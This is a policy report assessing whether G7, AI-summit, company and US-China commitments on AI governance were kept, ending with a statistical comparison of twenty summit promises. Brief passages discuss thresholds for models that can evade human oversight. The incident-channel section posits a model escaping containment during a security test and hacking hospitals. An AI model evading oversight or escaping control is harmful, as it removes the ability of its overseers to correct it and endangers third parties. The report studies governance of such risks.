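The second version has tick-boxes, so the answers can be counted. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. Twenty-six of these organisations build or use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Twenty of the 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, but only eight describe assessing an agent together with the tools, data and other systems it can reach. *Unmitigated?* (2026) calls the new version an improvement but warns that a company could describe its risk management without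 naming any of the risks it faces.

There is little evidence that the reports have changed how companies behave. Bogen and colleagues think that writing one can help a company assign responsibilities and notice gaps. This is plausible, especially for small firms with few safety practices in place, but they did not measure whether any company's safety practices improved. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework had submitted a report.

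### Kananaskis and Évian

The G7 made far more AI promises at Kananaskis in 2025, but most were about using the technology. According to *G7 France*, leaders made a record 70 digital commitments there, about two thirds of them on AI. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) points out that the discussions mostly left out the governance of the most advanced models.

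The compliance scores have the same gap. van Nieuwstadt and Goheen give final results for two promises that mention AI directly:

| Promise | Final score | Members with partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Sustain investment in AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms | 88% | Japan, United States |
| Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% | Japan, Britain |

Both scores are above the summit's average of 80 percent, but none of the 20 promises that the researchers assessed limits developers or reduces risks from advanced AI.

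Before the next summit, at Évian in June 2026, the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, citing national security, and the company had to suspend them for all customers. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that this alarmed governments that rely on American AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due to join the leaders for a working lunch on the summit's last day.

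The leaders' joint statement that day said that finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts would assess how the most advanced models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Like the Hiroshima instruction, this is work that officials can do without new laws or much money. The G7 Research Group has not yet scored the Évian promises, since its first report on a summit usually covers the period up to late December.

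The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) described it as a potential arrangement for a limited number of partners. The scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended, so it cannot be scored as a commitment. It would depend almost entirely on the United States, which could decide who gets access with or without the G7.

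### Who adopted the AI summit texts

The AI summits are often called leaders' summits, but only one of their main texts is clearly a leaders' joint statement.

| Summit | Text | Who agreed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, represented by a mix of leaders, ministers and officials |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU |
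| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, without the United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that they should study the risks together. The Seoul leaders supported cooperation between publicly funded safety institutes. Their ministers went further the next day and agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement.

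France broadened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and public access to AI, and gave less attention to safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech there that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying the text was not practical enough on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

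The refusals left the statement without the support of the United States, which had most of the leading developers, and Britain, which had started the summits. But they can't explain why the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds disappeared. The host had already changed the subject, and the text that the two governments rejected didn't contain any thresholds. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but its main themes were development and wider access to AI, and it did not revive the Seoul agenda.

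### Three deliverables

Three pieces of work from Bletchley and Seoul were supposed to continue between the summits. Two of them have.

**The International AI Safety Report.** At Bletchley, governments backed a review of the science on AI risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, and the first full version in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. Britain's AI institute provides the secretariat and continued to do so after Britain refused to sign in Paris. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, so governments can support it without agreeing on what to do.

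In Seoul, the leaders said they intended to bring their AI safety institutes together in a network. Officials launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, the EU and Kenya. Its members have since run joint tests of AI models to compare methods.

The network survived political change, but it and some of its members took new names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits a narrower focus on measurement. Members can agree on how to measure what a model can do even if they disagree about when it is too dangerous to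 release.

**Thresholds for severe risk.** The Seoul ministers wanted to identify the point at which an advanced model would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. Their examples included a model that gives real help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, and one that can evade human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The OECD held a public consultation on thresholds that summer, but the governments presented no joint thresholds there and don't appear to have agreed on any since.

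The ministers had given themselves nine months to meet their commitment, but they also faced an unsolved technical problem. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, linking that level to a model's capabilities, or choosing the right safeguards.

### Why the report and the network survived

The report and the institutes both had staff whose job was to continue the work, and governments were already paying them. The report's secretariat didn't need France or India to find staff for it. The institutes were also useful to their own governments, since a government that wants to know whether a model could help hackers needs someone to test it, whatever the next summit is about. The Hiroshima reporting framework survived for a similar reason after the G7 gave it to the OECD, which already had staff working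 on AI policy.

Nobody had the same responsibility for the thresholds. The ministers shared the task among 27 countries and the EU, and the French hosts did not have to put it on the agenda. A small secretariat might at least have published options.

But the thresholds also demanded much more of governments. A common threshold could require a government to tell one of its own companies to delay a valuable product, while a scientific report requires no action. The OECD's consultation suggests that staff alone would not have been enough, because it gave governments material to work with and they still reached no agreement. There are only three cases, and the hardest task also lacked an owner, so it is impossible to tell whether the difficulty or the lack of an owner mattered more.

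### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the start of the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. These are company promises that the British and South Korean governments arranged, so they are not part of the leaders' statement. They are more exact than anything the leaders signed. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to:

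- publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models
- set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable
- not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds
- publish details of the thresholds before the summit in France.

*Frontier AI safety framework* is the general name for such a policy. Companies name their own versions differently. Anthropic, for example, calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy.

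In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted only four companies with such a framework. Twelve of the 20 signatories eventually published one. Six had published none, including Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The other two signatories published narrower documents. IBM's summarises its existing practices, and Samsung's covers AI that runs on its devices.

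The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish their frameworks, since Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all did so in the first half of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached or opened. But The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors AI companies, found shortly after the summit that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept the promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment. It scores companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted areas. Scores range from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team published its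 reasons for each one.

| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Median of the 12 companies | 18% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% |
| A framework combining the best practice on every criterion | 54% |

The researchers compared the frameworks with what older industries do, which is a higher standard than the companies accepted in Seoul. A score of 18 percent therefore doesn't mean that a company broke 82 percent of its promises. The researchers also disclose that their employer, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. Others might well rank the companies differently, because this study counted only safety work that the frameworks mention.

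The findings on thresholds are the most relevant to the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it is willing to accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Companies also often say that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development. Such wording lets a company technically keep its promise while deciding each case as it likes.

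xAI's case shows that a company's own thresholds may do little to restrain it. Its draft framework set specific capability limits. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests, and the final framework in August left those limits out. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released the model without a model card, a document describing its tests and limitations, although the company had committed to sharing evaluation results.

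### Did the summits change what developers do?

The promises changed what some developers publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so those did not result from it. The summit probably had more influence on companies such as Amazon and G42, which published theirs at the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that did not sign, had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. This suggests that signing may have made a difference, but companies willing to sign were probably more willing to publish anyway.

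It is much harder to show that any company made a model safer, or held one back, because of its Seoul promise. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and acknowledge that a company might do more or less than its framework says. Checking would require access to test results and internal decisions, which the Seoul commitments don't give outsiders.

The frameworks may have had a larger effect by giving legislators something to build on. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. Legislators could have drawn on earlier company policies without the Seoul summit, but by the time they wrote these rules, many more companies had accepted the idea. No summit text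 provides for such a penalty, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A violation will be harder to prove if the company's framework is vague.

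## What have US and Chinese leaders' statements on AI produced?

At least one of the two governments has announced an agreement on AI after each of five meetings between American and Chinese presidents since November 2023. After the first four, through September 2026, each government issued its own account instead of signing a joint statement, so readers have to compare the two accounts to find out what both sides promised. This report classifies the fullest pair, from September 2026, as paired fact sheets.

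| Meeting | Promise | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Hold government talks on AI | One meeting, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Probably kept, but outsiders can't check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Hold an AI dialogue (no date) | First exchange in September 2026, during trade talks |
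| Washington, September 2026 | Hold the next exchange in, or by, November | The presidents met on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session |
| Washington, September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Too early to judge |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Involve humans in major military action (Bessent's account) | Too early to judge |

### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments, and China listed an AI dialogue among the results. Press reports before the summit had suggested that they would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear weapons control, but they agreed only to talk and set no date, agenda or number of meetings.

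Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. The American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese team. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to "setting up the table" and finds no concrete cooperation in either side's published statements. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

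That August the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but never did. By this September, the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The change of president in January 2025 can't fully explain this, because Biden was still in office for eight months after the Geneva talks.

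The leaders promised talks, and one meeting took place. A grader could give them full credit for that. Partial credit would be just as defensible, since one meeting barely counts as "talks" and the leaders never said how many meetings they wanted.

The two countries supported each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations in 2024. The General Assembly adopted the American one in March, before the Geneva meeting, and the Chinese one in July, so the meeting could have helped only with the second. Neither resolution is binding.

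### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not publicly taken this position before. Two months earlier, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, about 60 countries had endorsed a text with a similar line, but China had not joined them.

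The promise required little change from either country. The United States had already adopted a policy in 2022 of keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and there is no public evidence that China planned to let a machine make such decisions. In December 2024 a US defence law added that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Congress would probably have passed that provision without the Lima meeting.

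A shallow promise of this kind can still be worth making. Each side might fear that the other is automating its response to react faster, and feel pressure to do the same. A public statement by both presidents could reduce that fear a little, but it can't do much more without a way to check that both sides are keeping the promise. Satellites that can count missile silos can't show what software runs inside a command centre.

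The Lima statement also covers only the final decision and puts no limit on AI in early warning, intelligence analysis or the choice of targets. Suppose an AI system that analyses radar data reports a 95 percent chance that missiles are coming, and a president has ten minutes to respond. Both governments would be keeping their word because a human would still decide, but the president would be relying almost entirely on the machine.

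### A dialogue without a date

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May 2026, their governments described the result for AI differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" (quoted in Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in reply to a question that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

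A protocol would set out agreed practices, for example on how developers protect their models from theft, and somebody could later check whether companies followed them. The Chinese version, a dialogue, requires only that officials meet. It was easier to carry out, and it is the version that went ahead.

Reuters first reported the planned talks on 21 July. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. They cited the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. That fear may have been one American motive, but the presidents had agreed to talk two months before China formed the partnerships.

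The first exchange took place in September, during the eighth round of US-China trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September and called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Beijing promise therefore led to a meeting within about four months, slightly faster than the Woodside promise did.

Bessent used these talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that China had not yet said whether it accepted, and that the proposal left out American export controls on advanced chips. Leaving out the controls probably made the proposal easier for China to accept, since China had complained about American restrictions in Geneva.

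### The two September texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet late on the last evening, and China published a list of eight outcomes the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the list in full, and the State Council's website carried the same wording on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the American and Chinese passages, which match almost word for word.

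| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
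| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Officials must have negotiated these sentences, because two governments would not arrive at the same structure by chance. That makes them stronger evidence of a shared promise than the accounts from May.

The most visible difference is the name for AI. Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future AI that far exceeds human abilities. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list records no such agreement and uses the ordinary word for AI throughout, in English and in the original (Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识*, 2026). The White House announced that Trump signed an executive order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence"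 with the new term. The American government has therefore carried out an item that China seems never to have promised.

The two names could cause trouble if somebody read them literally. An accident with a fairly ordinary model is clearly an "AI incident", but an official who wanted to avoid reporting it could argue that it had nothing to do with superintelligence. This argument is unlikely as long as the American government uses the two terms for the same thing, though neither text has a definition that would rule it out.

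The dates also differ, so an exchange in October would have met the American deadline but missed the Chinese one. "By November" could mean before November begins, which would make a meeting on the 19th late, though most readers would probably take it to include the whole month.

A smaller difference is visible only in the Chinese text. The official English version promises a next "exchange", which could be almost any conversation, while the Chinese original says the next "dialogue" will be held in November, which sounds more like a formal session.

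### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had given a speech in New York about what to expect. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue in Shenzhen would involve sharing testing methods and creating the alert channel. In the passages quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them.

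Whether the two governments kept the promise depends on what counts as the exchange. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a news agency report, took the September wording to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, and by that standard the governments met the deadline. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) instead described an "AI-specific dialogue scheduled for November", and it is not clear that officials held one.

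The distinction matters because two presidents are unlikely to go through testing methods themselves. Specialists would probably need several days to compare how each country checks whether a model can help design a weapon. If the only exchange was a few minutes in a wider conversation about trade and Taiwan, the September promise was formally kept but produced little.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on human involvement in major military action. This could go well beyond Lima, since it would cover conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones, but it could also be weaker, depending on the wording. An officer who has five seconds to approve each target on a computer-generated list is involved in the attack, but few people would say the officer controls it. "Major" is also ambiguous. Sinking a warship is presumably major, but an attack by a swarm of small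 drones that pick their own targets might not be.

There were also reports of "minimum guardrails" for AI. These would be a change of direction for Trump, who said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. But the phrase could mean anything from a ban on certain uses to a shared list of good practices, so it is still too vague to check.

Bessent's remarks are only a readout, and without matching Chinese wording they carry less weight than the September promises. One reason for caution is that the "protocol" he described in May had become a dialogue by the time both governments put it in writing.

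### What would set off an alert?

The incident channel is the most practical of these promises. For example, a model belonging to an American company might get onto the internet by mistake during a security test and start breaking into the computers of Chinese hospitals. To Beijing, this would look much like an attack by the American government. A quick message through the channel, explaining that it was an accident and giving technical details to help stop the model, could protect the hospitals and prevent retaliation.

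For that to work, officials would need answers to several questions:

- How serious does an incident have to be before a government must report it?
- Does the duty cover accidents inside a laboratory, or only those that reach the other country?
- How quickly must the warning go out, and to whom?
- What does the other side have to do when it receives one?

Neither September text answers any of these questions. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent had said only that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. There is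 no public record of a test either.

The promise hasn't necessarily failed. The cyber hotline that Barack Obama and Xi agreed on in 2015 took about eleven months to start operating, and the AI channel is little more than two months old. The two governments may also have settled some details privately. But they set no deadline for the channel, so there is no date after which it would be late.

The choice of officials will matter because the Treasury, which has led the talks on the American side, has no particular expertise in testing AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has that expertise, but it is part of the Commerce Department. If an alert reached the Treasury at night, staff there would have to forward it to someone who understood it.

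Governments also depend on companies to tell them about accidents. Under California's SB 53, a large developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A federal official could therefore learn about an incident too late to give China a useful warning, unless the company reported it sooner.

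Even a well-designed channel works only if both sides want to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US Defense Secretary, although the telephone line was working. China said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Reporting one's own accidents is even harder. A government that admits it lost control of a model reveals a weakness to its main rival, and perhaps some of what the model can do. It also risks blame for damage that the other side might never have traced to it. The channel is therefore the only September promise with some depth, because using it honestly would require each government to do something it would normally avoid, while holding a dialogue requires almost nothing by comparison.

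Both governments would probably use it anyway in the worst cases. If a model is already spreading through the other country's networks, the incident will not stay secret for long, and a warning is the best way to show that the attack was not deliberate. Governments have much less incentive to report near misses, such as a model that escapes for an hour and does no damage, even though the other side could learn the most from those incidents.

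### AI inside the trade talks

The new dialogue began in 2026 under the trade negotiators, whereas diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting. This is a clear advantage because the trade teams meet often and both presidents care about the results. The Geneva group had no such reason to meet again and did not do so.

It also ties AI safety to the trade dispute. In September, the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could stop too, much as the climate envoys' working group did when China suspended it over Taiwan in 2022. China could also make its cooperation on incidents depend on access to American chips, even though the September proposal kept the two separate.

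Some observers are more optimistic. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make relations more durable and less dependent on the two leaders. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) shows that China also publicly welcomed the dialogue. But nobody has announced working-level arrangements for AI, such as a permanent group of officials, a schedule beyond November or a list of contacts.

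The two militaries may open a second channel. The Chinese list from September says that they will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It doesn't mention AI, but military officers would more naturally handle an accident with an autonomous weapon than trade officials would. A separate military channel might also stay open if the trade talks broke down.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December. An agreed text on military AI, or the name of an office that answers the incident channel, would be more informative than another statement that the dialogue is going well.

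## Do working groups, deadlines and verification explain which promises were kept?

In 20 well-documented cases, governments kept promises with a working group or a deadline about as often as promises without one. They kept promises with a provision for verification less often than promises without one. How much a promise required of them seems to have mattered more than any of these features.

### Twenty promises compared

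The table follows these rules:

- A promise counts if it appears in a text that leaders issued together, or in matching accounts that their governments issued separately (marked †).
- A feature counts if it was in the original text or if follow-up arrangements added it by the end of the next calendar year.
- A working group must be separate from the thing promised. If leaders promised only to hold talks, the talks don't count as their own working group.
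- A number to measure against is enough to count as a verification hook.
- A promise is deep if at least one major participant had to make a large change to its laws, spending or behaviour.
- "On time" means by the deadline, or within two years if there was none. A group keeps its promise if it reaches a shared target or if nearly all its members comply.
- "Lapsed" includes promises that a government carried out for a while and then broke.

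| Promise | Technology | Working group | Deadline | Verification hook | Depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia cyber messages through nuclear centres, 2013 | Cyber | Yes | No | No | Shallow | Kept on time |
| US–Russia group on cyber threats, 2013 | Cyber | No | Yes | No | Shallow | Begun, then lapsed |
| US–China pledge on commercial hacking, 2015† | Cyber | Yes | No | No | Deep | Begun, then lapsed |
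| US–China cyber hotline, 2015† | Cyber | Yes | No | No | Shallow | Kept on time |
| British–Russian pledge to honour the biological weapons ban, 1992 | Biotechnology | Yes | No | Yes | Deep | Begun, then lapsed |
| G8 ban on cloning children, 1997 | Biotechnology | No | No | No | Shallow | Kept late |
| G7 100 Days Mission, 2021 | Biotechnology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deep | Too early |
| US–China clean energy research centre, 2009 | Climate | No | Yes | Yes | Shallow | Kept on time |
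| US–China phase-down of HFCs, 2013 | Climate | Yes | No | No | Deep | Kept late |
| US emissions target, 2014 | Climate | No | Yes | Yes | Deep | Not carried out |
| Chinese target for non-fossil energy, 2014 | Climate | No | Yes | Yes | Shallow | Kept on time |
| US and China to join the Paris Agreement, 2016 | Climate | No | Yes | No | Shallow | Kept on time |
| G8 launch of 20 carbon capture projects, 2008 | Clean technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deep | Not carried out |
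| G20 phase-out of fossil fuel subsidies, 2009 | Clean technology | Yes | No | Yes | Deep | Not carried out |
| APEC tariff cuts, 2011 | Clean technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shallow | Kept on time (probably) |
| Mission Innovation's doubling of research budgets, 2015 | Clean technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deep | Not carried out |
| G7 Hiroshima AI discussions, 2023 | AI | Yes | Yes | No | Shallow | Kept on time |
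| US–China AI talks, 2023† | AI | No | No | No | Shallow | Begun, then lapsed |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | AI | Yes | No | No | Shallow | Kept on time |
| US–China AI incident channel, 2026† | AI | No | No | No | Deep | Too early |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample. People write about summit promises that succeed or fail conspicuously, so those with less noticeable outcomes are missing. Some rows, such as the hacking pledge and the hotline, come from the same joint statement, so they aren't independent.

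The table leaves out promises by ministers, envoys and companies. It also omits the 2024 promise on human control of nuclear weapons, which outsiders can't check, and minor items such as the US–China experts' group on cyber norms, which met only once. Another coder could reasonably choose different promises and change several entries.

### What the counts can prove

Without the two promises that are too early to judge, governments kept 10 of 18, two of them late.

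| Feature | Kept, with the feature | Kept, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | 6 of 11 | 4 of 7 |
| Deadline | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Verification hook | 3 of 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Depth | 1 of 7 | 9 of 11 |

Of the three features of wording, verification hooks show the largest gap. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables like this one, gives the probability of a gap at least this unlikely if hooks made no difference. It imagines dealing out the eight hooks at random among the 18 promises, 10 of which governments kept. The probability that exactly *k* of the hooks land on kept promises is:

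P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(8, 8 − *k*) / C(18, 8)

C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. There are 43,758 ways to assign the hooks to the promises, and 6,720 of them put exactly three on kept promises, a probability of 15 percent. Adding every other result that is no more likely than this one brings the total to 14,946 ways, or 34 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap like this about one time in three.

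With only 18 promises, the test could detect only a very large effect. For hooks to show a statistically significant benefit at the usual 5 percent level, governments would have had to keep at least seven of the eight promises with a hook and no more than three of the ten without one. The test would usually miss a feature that raised the chance of a promise being kept from 50 to 70 percent.

Small changes in coding also affect the results. Officials added the site visits to the 1992 promise on biological weapons more than seven months after the leaders' declaration. If those visits don't count, the figures for hooks become three of seven and seven of 11.

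For depth, the same test gives a probability of 1.3 percent. That is much stronger evidence, but it has two weaknesses. Anyone who codes depth today already knows which promises failed, and may rate those promises as more demanding as a result. The table also covers four features, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a striking result by chance. Multiplying the probability by four, a standard correction, raises it to just over 5 percent.

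### Working groups

Each meeting of a working group gives officials a date by which they need something to report. The US–China hotline is the best example of this effect. Ministers settled its procedures at their second meeting, and it was running by their third.

The pledge on commercial hacking fits this explanation worst, although the same ministers were responsible for it. The US Justice Department described their dialogue as "a means of ensuring that these commitments are upheld". But the ministers had no agreed way to measure theft, so they could meet on schedule while the hacking continued.

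Governments kept all five of the shallow promises that had a working group and four of the six that didn't. The difference comes from the coding rules. Both unkept promises were promises to hold talks, which the rules count as having no separate working group. If promises to hold talks are left out, governments kept every shallow promise, with or without a working group.

A standing body may still be worth having for other reasons. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create boards on trade and investment. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, considers these boards more valuable than China's promised purchases of American goods, because China can delay or revise a purchase while a board gives both sides somewhere to keep bargaining. This supports having a place to settle disputes, but it doesn't imply that either side will keep a particular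 promise.

### Deadlines

A deadline makes it harder for officials to put off a decision. The best example is the promise to join the Paris Agreement in 2016, because both presidents had the power to act and did so within six months.

The US–Russia group on cyber threats is the worst case because it was late even in holding a first meeting, which is among the easiest promises to keep. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, the fact sheet issued with the presidents' statement in June 2013, said the group would start work "within the next month". It first met on 21 and 22 November, about four months late, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* (2013). The two sides agreed to meet regularly, but Russia annexed Crimea four months later.

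Deadlines look slightly better if only promises kept on time count. Governments kept five of the nine promises with a deadline on time, and three of the nine without one. But the two-year limit for undated promises is arbitrary. With a four-year limit, the agreement on HFCs would also count as on time, and the gap would narrow to five to four. The table therefore gives little evidence that deadlines help, and little support for the G20 regressions that link them with lower compliance.

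### Verification hooks

Verification can work by embarrassing governments that fall short, or by reassuring each side that the other is complying. No promise in the table clearly shows either effect. The APEC tariff cuts come closest, because all 21 members published plans that outsiders could compare with their tariffs, but most of those tariffs were already low enough to meet the promise.

The biological weapons promise had by far the most intrusive checks, but it is the worst fit for the idea that verification explains which promises were kept. Inspectors visited four civilian sites, but Russia never let them into the military ones, and the talks failed. A government that can break a promise can usually also block the inspections meant to check it.

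Hooks, such as numbers and reviews, probably look harmful because leaders attach them to deep, or demanding, promises. Five of the eight promises with a hook were deep, compared with two of the ten without one. Governments kept all three shallow promises with a hook and six of the eight without one.

### Other explanations for the failures

A breakdown in relations between the governments explains some failures very well. The breakdown over Crimea ended the US–Russia cyber group, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the two countries' talks on ransomware.

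But a break in relations clearly explains only one of the eight failures in the table. Relations between Washington and Beijing were fairly calm when their AI talks stopped after one meeting, and the G8's carbon capture projects failed without a quarrel between governments. The link through the nuclear centres survived the break over Crimea, so a break mainly threatens promises that depend on regular meetings.

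**A change of administration** is the most obvious explanation for the missed US emissions target, since Trump repealed Obama's main policy for power stations. It may also have weakened the hacking pledge. It can't explain why the AI talks stopped, because Biden was still in office, or why Congress kept raising research budgets under Trump. The agreement on HFCs survived several changes of president.

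The threat of sanctions clearly mattered for the hacking pledge because it got China to negotiate, but much of the fall in hacking had come earlier.

A later account from FireEye suggests the threat mattered more. Its chief technology officer said in November 2016 that the company was conducting three to ten investigations of Chinese spying a month for its corporate clients, down from an average of 35, according to Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump* (2016). Commercial hacking had stayed high in Europe and risen in Asia. If China's internal reforms had been the main cause, Europe should have seen a similar drop. But FireEye's June 2016 report had found fewer break-ins outside the United States as well, so the company's evidence is mixed. The hacking pledge is also the only one in the table backed by a specific penalty, so there is no similar pledge to compare it with.

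**Policies already under way at home** explain the successes better than any feature of the wording. China was already on course for its energy target, most APEC tariffs were already under the limit, and several governments had AI safety institutes before they promised to connect them. Germany and Britain had laws on cloning before the G8 promised a ban. This explanation overlaps heavily with the one based on depth. But an existing policy doesn't guarantee success. The United States had already proposed its main policy for power stations when it announced its emissions target, and it still missed the target.

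### The Nuclear Security Summits

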